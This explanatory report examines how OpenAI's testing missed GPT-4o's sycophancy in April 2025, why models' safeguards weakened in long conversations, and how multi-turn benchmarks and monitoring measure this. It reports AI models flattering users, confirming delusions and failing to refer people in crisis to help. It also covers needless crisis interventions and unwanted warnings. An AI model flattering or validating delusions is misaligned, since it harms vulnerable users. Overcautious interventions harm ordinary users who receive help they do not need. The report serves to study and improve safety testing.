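| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | No reported obstacle to release |
| Hands-on testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talk with the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off |
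| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

The fault came from a combination of changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the invented example of the flawed business plan, a change in the weights had the same effect.

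In November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries added an account from inside the company, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had created many candidate versions and chosen a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

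HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member told the reporters that HH had felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language.

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if that discussion never entered the formal test results. OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been talking about the risk for some time. The difference still matters because a manager can more easily discount vague unease than a named fault that the company's own Model Spec discourages.

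OpenAI had to decide whether its testers' subjective impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good numbers. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call."

Users started complaining almost at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential." OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

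The rollback restored GG, a version from late March. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in math, science and coding.

HH was the default for only about four days, so it cannot explain conversations that lasted for weeks or the puzzling emails Altman received in March. Those involved other versions of GPT-4o, which had also passed OpenAI's checks. The May review is therefore direct evidence of how OpenAI missed an episode of blatant flattery, but only indirect evidence of how it missed the slower failures.

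### Five explanations, and how much each one covers

Outside observers drew different lessons from April. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company had not run the right tests. The AI newsletter Interconnects attributed the problem to a signal that OpenAI could not measure. According to *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, OpenAI's own explanation was that it had given too little weight to its hands-on testers.

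These explanations are compatible, and the long conversations add two more, the format of the tests and the rarity of the cases. The evidence supports them to different degrees:

| Explanation | April 2025 update | Failures in long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Test format | Explains little | Probably the main reason for missing safeguard weakening |
| Topics not covered | Explains much | Explains much for delusions and emotional reliance, little for suicide |
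| Rarity | Explains almost nothing | Explains why ordinary use before release revealed little, but not why targeted tests were missing |
| Misleading success measures | Explains much | Explains much for emotional reliance and some delusions |
| Warnings overruled | The immediate reason for the launch | Some evidence, most of it indirect or disputed |

### Test format and missing topics

The Raines blame the format of OpenAI's tests. Their complaint, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o's safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts" although it had designed the model for long conversations. They infer this from the system card for GPT-5, a later model, so OpenAI's internal test records would be better evidence.

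If the allegation is correct, it would be a good explanation for why testing missed the weakening of safeguards. OpenAI had already trained its models to respond safely to suicidal users and tested them on the subject. But in August 2025, it said these safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges. A single-turn test is the shortest exchange possible, so it would have measured the safeguards where they were most reliable.

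An outside comparison in October 2025 found a similar gap in GPT-5. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, judged it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had made its safeguards meaningfully more reliable in long conversations.

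Single-turn testing explains little about the April episode. The reply about the soggy cereal cafe was a bad answer to a single question, and a single-turn sycophancy test with a similar question might have caught the problem, but OpenAI had no such test. OpenAI also misjudged the evidence it had from longer exchanges. Its testers spent significant time with each model and noticed something wrong. People in the A/B test could talk to ChatGPT for as long as they liked, but the results looked good because the company was measuring whether people liked the model.

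OpenAI had already named sycophancy as a fault, but it acknowledged that it had no evaluation tracking it before deployment. It also acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance and on mirroring, the tendency to reflect a user back at themselves, had not become part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Such tests are a sensible way to check whether a chatbot will help with weapons or fraud, but in a delusional spiral the user is the person at risk and isn't trying to misuse anything.

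The same omission lasted beyond April. OpenAI wrote in August that its initial mitigations had prioritized acute self-harm over other forms of distress. When GPT-5 launched that month, OpenAI had no baseline test for emotional reliance or for delusions, psychosis and mania. It wrote both tests afterward and ran them on the version of August 15:

| Test | Share of replies without disallowed content, GPT-5 of August 15, 2025 |
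|---|---|
| Self-harm, user expresses intent | 87.4% |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 50.7% |
| Mental health: delusions, psychosis or mania (new test) | 27.3% |

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its models were not yet handling well, so ordinary users would have seen far fewer bad replies. But the older self-harm test was built the same way, and GPT-5 did much better on it. The comparison is rough because the three tests may not be equally hard, but the model was probably weakest on the subjects OpenAI had only just begun to measure.

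The lack of a sycophancy test explains the missing warning, but it's less clear that a test would have prevented the launch. Adler asked what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. The company could have seen a poor score and launched anyway. In April 2025 it had some tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but used them more to follow progress than to block a release. It might have used a sycophancy score the same way.

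### How rare cases escape a sample

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a tester picks *n* users at random. The chance that none of them shows such signs is 0.9993ⁿ, and it falls to 5% when

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9993) ≈ 4,280

The tester therefore needs to sample about 4,300 users for a 95% chance of including at least one case. Sampling messages instead would require roughly 30,000, because OpenAI found the signs in about 0.01% of messages.

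One case is far too few to compare two versions of a model. Suppose the old version answers these users badly 10% of the time and the new one 20%. Detecting that difference would take about 200 such users per version, by a standard calculation (80% power at the 5% significance level). Since they make up 0.07% of users, each version would need about 285,000 users in total. OpenAI had enough users for a trial of that size, but someone would also have had to find the 200 in each group and grade the replies they got. Overall averages would hide them, because even if all 200 in a group stopped using ChatGPT, the share of people returning would drop by only 0.07 percentage points.

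People at risk are much more common than people with visible signs of an emergency. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that ChatGPT's constant validation was most dangerous for people prone to delusional thinking, who by some estimates make up 5% to 15% of the population. At 5%, a random group of 59 users has a 95% chance of including at least one such person. OpenAI's A/B test very probably included many of them. But a delusion may take days or weeks to build, and OpenAI has not published how long the test lasted.

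The rarity of these conversations is a poor excuse for not testing them, because testers can write the cases themselves. A psychiatrist could write a hundred conversations with deluded users without waiting for a real one. Explicit signs of suicidal planning are also rare, yet OpenAI had tests for suicide before April 2025. OpenAI also cites low prevalence as a reason to run structured tests of difficult scenarios before release.

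It is hard to know what to write in a test conversation. Real conversations would have helped, but in spring 2025 OpenAI's investigators were not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the company was not systematically collecting cases it could have used to build better tests.

None of this applies to the flattery in April. It was so common that users noticed it within hours.

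### Ratings that rewarded the fault

The April A/B test had a more basic problem than its size. OpenAI had just added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, then used the same kind of ratings to help judge the result. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a test that counts approval, whether or not its answers have improved. The test could show that the new reward had worked as intended, but it wasn't an independent check on whether adding it was a good idea.

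The usage figures had the same weakness, because people in a delusional spiral or with a harmful attachment also keep coming back. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI had begun to track how often people used the product, and that this was controversial inside the company. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

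In its first explanation of the April update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery, which many people find tiresome after a while, but it might not help with delusions. The people who wrote to Altman in March were delighted with ChatGPT, and some of them would probably have given it the highest rating even after a month.

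OpenAI kept usage as a goal after the episode. In October 2025, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the newer, safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by year's end. A growth target doesn't prove that usage would outweigh a safety concern at the next launch. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that in June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed the company for documents on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged. Records of those decisions may therefore become public.

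Misleading user ratings are a weaker explanation for the failures involving suicide and weakened safeguards. OpenAI had separate safety tests for these, and a dangerous reply would fail such a test even if the user liked it.

### Warnings without a veto

The testers' doubts were OpenAI's last chance to stop the April update before it reached everyone. These testers were there to catch what automated tests and A/B tests might miss, so their hands-on check adds almost nothing if good results from those tests are enough to dismiss their doubts. The people who overruled them did have some reason to, since the A/B test reflected the choices of actual users, while the testers' objection was that the model felt wrong. A company that shelved every version someone disliked would release very little.

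OpenAI's rules made these failures likely to reach users because they did not treat problems with a model's personality or general behavior as grounds for blocking a launch. OpenAI said in its review that it would now block launches over such problems, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

There is less evidence that managers dismissed warnings about long conversations. The clearest example is the proposal for break reminders, which lapsed in 2025 after some staff questioned the study behind it. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the far more serious allegation that Altman personally overruled his safety team and compressed months of safety testing into one week for the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, a year before the sycophantic update. If so,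 lack of time would also help explain the missed failures, because long conversations take longer to write, run and grade than single messages. But more time would have helped with delusions only if someone had planned to test for them.

The return to GG is harder to blame on testing. By the end of April, OpenAI knew that GPT-4o was too sycophantic, and its chief executive had said so publicly about more than one update. The company still made GG the default again. In an emergency, going back to the previous version was the quickest and safest technical choice, and an older version would have lacked months of other improvements. But GG stayed in use that spring while people had some of the conversations that later led to hospital stays and lawsuits.

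OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT more than nine months after the April rollback. Officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping the model partly because the company found its potential for harm difficult to contain, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*.

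## Tests built on whole conversations and the improvements they record

To test a chatbot beyond its first reply, a tester needs the rest of a conversation. It can come from a recording, from a second model that plays the user, or from real people. Each source exposes different failures:

| Method | Procedure | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay test | Give the model a recorded conversation up to some message and grade its next reply | Whether a particular history makes the reply worse | The recorded user never reacts to the new reply |
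| Simulated-user test | Have a second model play the user, then grade each reply or the whole conversation | Failures that build up as the two sides respond to each other | The simulated user may not behave like a person |
| Monitoring of real traffic | Run classifiers over actual conversations, review some by hand, and compare failure rates before and after a change | How the finished product behaves at the lengths people really reach | Users have already received the bad replies |
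| Study that follows people | Record people's symptoms, sleep and relationships for months, ideally after randomly assigning them different chatbots | Whether better replies leave people better off | It is slow, and rare harms require enormous numbers of people |

### What a recording cannot answer

Suppose a man asks a chatbot in his tenth message whether he should resign from his job to work on his formula. The chatbot encourages him, and in his eleventh message he says he has resigned. A tester replays the conversation with a newer model, which advises him to show the formula to a mathematician first. That reply earns a good grade, but in the eleventh message he still says he has resigned, because he wrote it in response to the original chatbot.

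The newer model's advice might have kept him in his job, in which case the replay tests the model on a crisis it would have prevented. Or he might have called the advice cowardly and argued for thirty more messages until the model gave in, and the replay would miss that failure. Replay scores, including DelusionEval's, can therefore be too harsh or too generous.

The advantage of a replay over a simulated user is that a difference between two models' scores can't come from the user. A simulated user reacts differently to each model, so by the tenth message the models may be dealing with quite different situations.

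### Real traffic and real people

Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) describes monitoring that combines automated systems with human reviewers and draws on usage logs, user feedback and social media. This monitoring covers moods and subjects that no tester thought of, but a classifier finds only what someone built it to recognize.

False alarms can greatly distort an estimate of how many users are in distress, but they distort a before-and-after comparison less. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 conversations, of which only 300 involve someone in distress. The chatbot answers 60 of those 300 badly before an update and 21 badly afterward. The failure rate falls from 20% to 7% of the real cases, or from 6% to 2.1% of all flagged conversations, a 65% drop either way. The comparison holds only if the false alarms contain no bad replies and the mix of users stays the same.

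The trials of loneliness and dependence followed people for up to a month, but none of them tested whether a developer's safety update helped anyone. Such a test for delusions would have to be very large. If one user in 1,000 developed a serious delusion within a year and a safer chatbot prevented a fifth of these cases, researchers would need about 350,000 people per version to detect the difference (80% power at the 5% level). If they enrolled only people at high risk, of whom perhaps 5% would become ill, they would need about 6,700 per version, which is large for a clinical trial but possible.

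### Spiral-Bench and the choice of simulated user

In the summer of 2025, the researcher Sam Paech created Spiral-Bench, one of the first public tests for delusional spirals. Kimi K2, an openly available model, plays a trusting and easily influenced "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. Some conversations begin with a conspiracy theory, others with a new theory of physics or questions about AI consciousness. GPT-5 judges each reply, marking good behaviors, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and bad ones, such as reinforcing a delusion or claiming to be conscious.

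The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored more than 86 points, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. GPT-5 graded itself, so its score warrants some caution.

The ranking also depends on the simulated user. *AI induced psychosis*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a similar test with different characters. Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with the new characters. The post attributes this to the model being susceptible to Spiral-Bench's seeker in particular. A developer that trained only against the seeker could raise its Spiral-Bench score without making the model safer for other users.

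### Distress with and without a delusion

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a delusion from the effect of distress. The study drew on 40 reported cases to create 30 fictional users, played by a Qwen model. Each user had 16-turn conversations in two versions, one in which the user was only distressed and one in which the same distress came with a delusion about a sentient AI, a spiritual mission or a bond with an AI.

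The user's distress rose from none to mild to moderate, and in the last four turns the user also voiced thoughts of harming themselves or others. Three schedules varied the length of the earlier phases. A model judge scored whether the replies confirmed the delusion, enabled harm, and directed the user to help. These measures came from *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an earlier test with 16 scenarios of 12 turns each.

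GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. OLMo-3-7B directed users to help at least once in the last four turns in 66% of conversations without a delusion, but in 22% of those with one. The three schedules made no detectable difference to the average results.

When the researchers told the weaker models to rate the user's distress before replying, the models recognized it almost equally often in both versions, but they failed to act on it when the user gave a delusional reason for the harm. In delusional conversations, longer runs of replies accepting the user's premises correlated with fewer referrals to help (−0.44), whereas in the others they correlated with slightly more (+0.26).

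Aquilina and colleagues then tried to improve the four open models with extra instructions. Having the models rate the user's distress before each reply made them less likely to enable harm, but not when the user was deluded. The best results came from having the model check for a delusion and write itself a recommendation on how to respond, which made it confirm delusions less. But Llama-3.1-8B detected delusions in 62% of the messages that contained none, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the real ones.

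The simulated user reacted to every reply, so each set of instructions led to a different conversation, and the researchers couldn't separate the quality of the replies from their effect on the conversation's direction. They suggest replaying the same conversation history under each set of instructions. The two best models' near-perfect results also come from conversations of only 16 turns, far shorter than those that led to lawsuits.

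### A suicide-risk test designed by clinicians

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated-user test for suicide risk, designed with clinicians and suicide prevention experts. It has 100 fictional users, 30 each at high, medium and low risk and 10 at no risk. They also differ in age, isolation, recent troubles and how openly they talk about suicide. Each has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot.

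A model judge reads the whole conversation and answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, in an order that depends on its earlier answers. The questions cover whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, was supportive and stayed within the limits of what an AI should do. The test also marks down a chatbot that flags risk in a clearly harmless remark or keeps repeating rigid safety questions, so a chatbot can't get a high score by recommending a crisis line to everyone.

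The simulated users needed a lot of adjustment. Early versions wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The researchers told later versions to end the conversation if they no longer expected useful answers, and many then left in apparent frustration. Assuming 200 conversations per model, the published message counts average about 10 to 13 replies per conversation, so a 30-turn limit doesn't mean that most conversations run close to 30 turns.

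Simulated users are still somewhat artificial. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians found that the simulated users generally conveyed the intended level of risk but were repetitive. The users disclosed their risk exactly as openly as instructed only a minority of the time, although most mismatches were small. These flaws matter because the hardest case for a chatbot is someone who mentions suicide once, indirectly, and changes the subject.

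### Why simulated conversations stay short

*SPINE* (2026) tests whether a model abandons a correct answer when a simulated user argues with it for up to 25 turns. In one run, the model correctly explained that a device worked by electromagnetic metal detection and still maintained this at turn 9. It gave in at turn 12, so a ten-turn test would have recorded a success.

Longer tests are expensive because both models reread the conversation at every turn. If each turn adds *k* tokens, the total amount of text a model reads over *T* turns is

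k + 2k + … + Tk = k × T(T + 1) / 2

That is 465*k* for 30 turns and 125,250*k* for 500 turns, about 270 times as much. Belli and colleagues put the cost of testing one developer's model at around $220. If the cost grew in the same proportion, a 500-turn version would cost very roughly $60,000. A university group might struggle to pay that for every new model, but a leading AI company could easily afford it.

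### ChatGPT's website and its programming interface

Researchers usually reach a model through its programming interface (API), which lets software send thousands of messages automatically. Most people use the website or app, where the company may add a system prompt, filters and other layers. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested whether models behave the same way through both. They ran 14 of Spiral-Bench's scenarios with GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the API and the website, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Research assistants pasted the simulated user's messages into the website by hand.

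The assistants marked good and bad behaviors in each reply and rated their strength from 1 to 3. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior through the API as on the website. It referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website, which implies that it hardly ever did so through the API. GPT-5 differed less between the two and behaved somewhat worse on the website. So researchers can't apply a standard correction to API results.

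GPT-4o averaged 1.98 for sycophancy through the API and 1.66 on the website, while GPT-5 averaged 0.77 and 0.78. Each combination had 14 conversations, so only large differences are informative. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether the difference in sycophancy was statistically significant.

On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall. GPT-4o did so most at turn 4 and less afterward, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. A single average would have hidden this difference, which matters to someone who is getting worse. GPT-5 showed about a third as much bad behavior as GPT-4o, but it still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply.

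Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results with Paech's from August. GPT-5 had gone from showing roughly ten times as much bad behavior as good to roughly the reverse, though the API and model name were the same. OpenAI's October 3 update to ChatGPT's default model is a likely explanation. The August result is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's high launch score on Spiral-Bench, but the two probably come from different models. OpenAI offered several under the name GPT-5, and Kirgis and colleagues had used the one meant to match ChatGPT's default.

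### How reliable the graders are

All these results depend on someone, or some model, deciding which replies are bad. Researchers check this by having several graders score the same replies:

| Test | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Belli and colleagues, suicide risk | 0.77 | At least 0.77 |
| Aquilina and colleagues, safety measures | 0.77 to 0.88 | 0.72 to 0.82 |
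| Aquilina and colleagues, empathy measures | 0.27 to 0.49 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Kirgis and colleagues, individual behaviors | 0.41 | Higher than between people |

The first three rows use measures that correct for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last row is an ordinary correlation, so it is only roughly comparable. People agree fairly well on whether a reply referred the user to a doctor, but much less on whether it was dismissive or validated the user's feelings. This makes emotional reliance harder to grade than suicide risk.

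Belli and colleagues attribute part of their high agreement to splitting the judgment into narrow questions. Aquilina and colleagues gave their judge only the latest exchange and up to three earlier ones, so it could not have detected a problem that came from the conversation as a whole.

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of the replies they rated as desirable or undesirable. OpenAI calls this fair reliability, but how good it is depends on how many of the replies were undesirable, because raters can agree by luck. Cohen's kappa removes that element:

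κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If clinicians agreed on 74% of replies, kappa would depend on how often they called a reply undesirable. If each did so half the time, they would agree by chance 50% of the time, and kappa would be 0.48. If each did so a fifth of the time, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be 0.19. OpenAI didn't publish the rate needed to tell which case is closer.

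A high score can also come from a lenient judge. A judge that passed every good reply and half of the bad ones would give a score of 92% to a model that answered well 84% of the time.

### What OpenAI changed in October 2025

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its October 3 update, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's answers. The company trained the model to recognize distress, avoid affirming delusions and encourage contact with other people. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks in long sessions. It added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

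OpenAI measured the results with a model judge on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per subject, in real traffic, and through clinicians' ratings. The third column below follows from the second:

| Subject | Replies that met OpenAI's standard, August to October | Fall in failures on that test | Fall in failures in real traffic | Clinicians' estimate of the fall, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
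| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | About 80% | 42% |

For suicide, the three estimates are fairly close. For the two subjects that OpenAI had just begun to test, the automated figures are more than twice the clinicians'. The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o rather than the August version of GPT-5, but that probably doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 already handled mental health emergencies better than GPT-4o, so a comparison with GPT-4o should have shown a bigger improvement.

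A more likely reason is that OpenAI trained the model to follow OpenAI's detailed guidelines and then graded it against them, while clinicians applied additional standards. The test cases were also deliberately hard, which left a lot of room for improvement. The clinicians' 39% to 52% is therefore the more cautious estimate, though still a substantial improvement. Kirgis and colleagues' results for GPT-5 also suggest an improvement.

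For long conversations, OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on a new set of difficult cases, but it did not say how many turns the conversations had. The chart showing this result covers conversations in which the user asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide, so the figure may be a poor guide to how the models respond to users who never ask. A model can also reliably withhold instructions and still fail to help a suicidal user. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 never facilitated self-harm in the main test but failed to discourage it in 30% of replies.

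OpenAI also did not say whether the 95% refers to replies or to whole conversations. If it refers to replies, the share of conversations without a failure could be far lower. For example, if errors were independent, only 36% of conversations with 20 risky messages would be free of failures.

### Safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI described a way to carry warning signs from one chat into another. When a conversation contains signs of serious danger, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note, which OpenAI calls a safety summary. If the note is relevant to a later conversation, ChatGPT can take it into account, for example by withholding details it would normally give. OpenAI keeps these summaries separate from the memory feature that personalizes replies. They address a gap between chats that OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025.

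OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a single conversation. In its tests of long conversations, safe responses "improved by 50%" for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, were 39% and 52%. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so very different results would fit the 50% figure:

| Possible meaning | Safe responses before | Safe responses after |
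|---|---|---|
| Safe responses became half as common again | 20% | 30% |
| The same, from a higher starting rate | 64% | 96% |
| Failures fell by half | 90% | 95% |
| Safe responses rose by 50 percentage points | 45% | 95% |

The updated model still fails in most cases in the first row but rarely fails in the last. Readers can't tell from the 50% how many dangerous replies remain, or whether the model is now safer on suicide, where it improved by 50%, than on violence, where it improved by 16%.

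The most natural reading is that the rate of safe responses rose by half. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the starting rate would have been at most 67% for suicide and self-harm, and at most 86% for harm to others. If so, seven months after OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in long conversations, its model was failing at least a third of the time on another set of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Both figures can be correct because reliability depends on which long conversations the tester chooses, and OpenAI designed the newer cases so that the danger emerged gradually.

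The update covers suicide, self-harm and violence toward others. OpenAI mentioned biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions, but not delusions or emotional reliance, which also develop across many chats.

### Anthropic's results and what is known about Gemini

When the Claude 4.5 models were its newest, Anthropic reported these scores for suicide and self-harm:

| Model | Appropriate replies to single risky messages | Appropriate multi-turn conversations |
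|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% |

The single-turn scores are within two points of one another, while the multi-turn scores span 30 points. The older Opus 4.1 would have looked almost as safe as its successors if Anthropic had tested only single messages. Anthropic also ran a replay test in which the models had to continue real conversations that users had shared with the company. Sonnet 4.5 responded appropriately in 73% of them, and Opus 4.1 in 36%.

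Progress since then has been less steady. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that it had largely dealt with this by changing its app's system prompt. Its card for Claude Opus 5 says the model's multi-turn behavior was similar to that of the previous Opus model, though its answers in some discussions about reducing harm were longer and more detailed than is desirable. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards in certain fields, did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests.

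Much of the protection now comes from the Claude app's system prompt, which raised Fable 5.1's multi-turn score on suicide and self-harm from 60% to 94%. A company that builds its own product on the model has to write its own prompt. Instructions at the start of a context may also lose influence as a conversation grows, so the protection may weaken.

These tests are small. If the margins of error that Anthropic gives (±14 points for the 60% and ±7 for the 94%) are 95% intervals, each figure comes from about 45 or 50 conversations. Two models with scores near 60% would then have to differ by about 20 points for the gap to be statistically significant. A new model reported to do "about as well" as the last one could therefore be considerably worse.

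For Google's Gemini, the clearest evidence comes from outside testers. Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* reports extensive multi-turn testing on 13 mental health topics. Gemini gave helpful answers to short prompts that made the condition obvious, but couldn't do so in longer exchanges, where it mirrored the user's emotions and became sycophantic. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists what the company evaluated, starting with abilities such as reasoning, software tool use and performance in different languages.

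Google has since changed the Gemini app to display crisis hotlines more prominently when it detects a risk of self-harm, according to HMP Global's *Behavioral Health AI Safety* (2026). Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes an effort by the company's clinical, engineering and safety teams to connect people in crisis with human support.

### Interventions that nobody needed

Safeguards also affect people who are well. If ChatGPT wrongly treated 1% of 800 million weekly users as in crisis, eight million people a week would receive help they didn't need. That is several times the number OpenAI believes show explicit signs of suicidal planning. Most would lose only a few seconds, but a novelist who sees a hotline number after every dark scene she writes will learn to ignore it, and may still ignore it when she needs it.

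Developers measure needless interventions less thoroughly than missed danger. The Claude 4.5 models refused fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, according to Anthropic, but a chatbot can answer a question and still add an unwanted warning. Belli and colleagues' test has ten no-risk users, who provide only 20 conversations per model. A sample that small could easily miss a chatbot that intervenes needlessly in 5% of ordinary conversations.

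Tone matters even when a concern is justified, because a frightened person who feels dismissed may close the chat before reaching the advice to call someone. In Aquilina and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as safe as GPT-5.5 but nearly twice as dismissive of users' feelings (0.71 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2). These results suggest that a chatbot can refuse to endorse a delusion without being so dismissive.

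Changing one behavior may affect others. OpenAI reported that between the August and October versions of GPT-5, accuracy on a set of about 4,000 factual questions fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. The changes are small, and nothing shows that the mental health training caused them, but they're a reason to keep testing ordinary abilities after a safety update.

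Safety summaries seem to cause little annoyance, since OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between everyday replies written with and without them. Their effect on privacy is harder to judge. Someone may open a new chat specifically to avoid bringing up what they said on a bad night, and OpenAI says only that it keeps the summaries for "a limited time", without saying how long. It rated the summaries 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes. If a summary recorded a fictional character's suicidal thoughts as the user's own, ChatGPT could become guarded in a later chat without the user knowing why.

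Companies also have to decide whether a chatbot should end a dangerous conversation. The Raines argue that OpenAI could have ended their son's conversations and did not. Megan Jones Bell, Google's clinical director, opposes ending crisis conversations in general. According to HMP Global, Google believes that shutting them down "could do more harm than good", and it designed Gemini to stay in the conversation and guide the user to human help. Staying is safer only if the chatbot's replies are still good after hundreds of messages. If the model has already spent weeks confirming a delusion, ending the chat and offering a human contact may be better than another reply, although the user could then open a different chatbot.

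## What the failures imply for judging whether a model is aligned

The failures of 2025 support an argument about how much a good test result can establish:

1. Developers judged their models safe to release largely on short exchanges.
2. People also use the models in long conversations, where the models behave differently.
3. Nobody could have worked out that difference from the results of the short tests.
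4. Passing short tests is therefore weak evidence that a model is aligned in long use.

A model could behave perfectly in long conversations even if all of this is true. The conclusion is only about how much passing a test should reassure anyone.

### The three premises

OpenAI's staff and the people in its A/B tests could talk with a new model at length, so the company did not rely on short exchanges alone. But the staff's doubts could not block a release, and the A/B tests measured whether users liked the model. Outside research did not fill the gap because, according to Aquilina and colleagues, earlier work on chatbots and mental health largely examined general therapeutic quality or responses to a single message from someone in crisis. The first premise best fits OpenAI's releases up to August 2025. By 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting tests on longer conversations.

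The second premise can hold even if most conversations are short, because short tests may still miss most of a chatbot's replies. Suppose 990 of every 1,000 conversations have three turns and the other ten have 500. The short ones make up 99% of conversations, but the ten long ones contain 5,000 of the 7,970 replies, or 63%. Many of the severe cases reported in 2025 also came from very long conversations.

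Long conversations made some models safer, which is a better objection, but the premise requires only that behavior differs between short and long conversations. In the experiment with "Lee", a fictional deluded user, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 intervened more firmly when they had the conversation history. 404 Media took the results as evidence that companies can improve their safety mechanisms. A test on opening messages would have underrated Claude and overrated GPT-4o, which became less safe. The argument therefore shows that short tests can mislead in either direction, though not that long conversations make every model dangerous.

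The third premise is weaker for flattery, because a short test on the right subject would have given some warning. GPT-4o praised the soggy cereal cafe in answer to a single question, and a model that flatters people in its first reply will probably do so in its hundredth. But a short test doesn't help when the first reply is sound.

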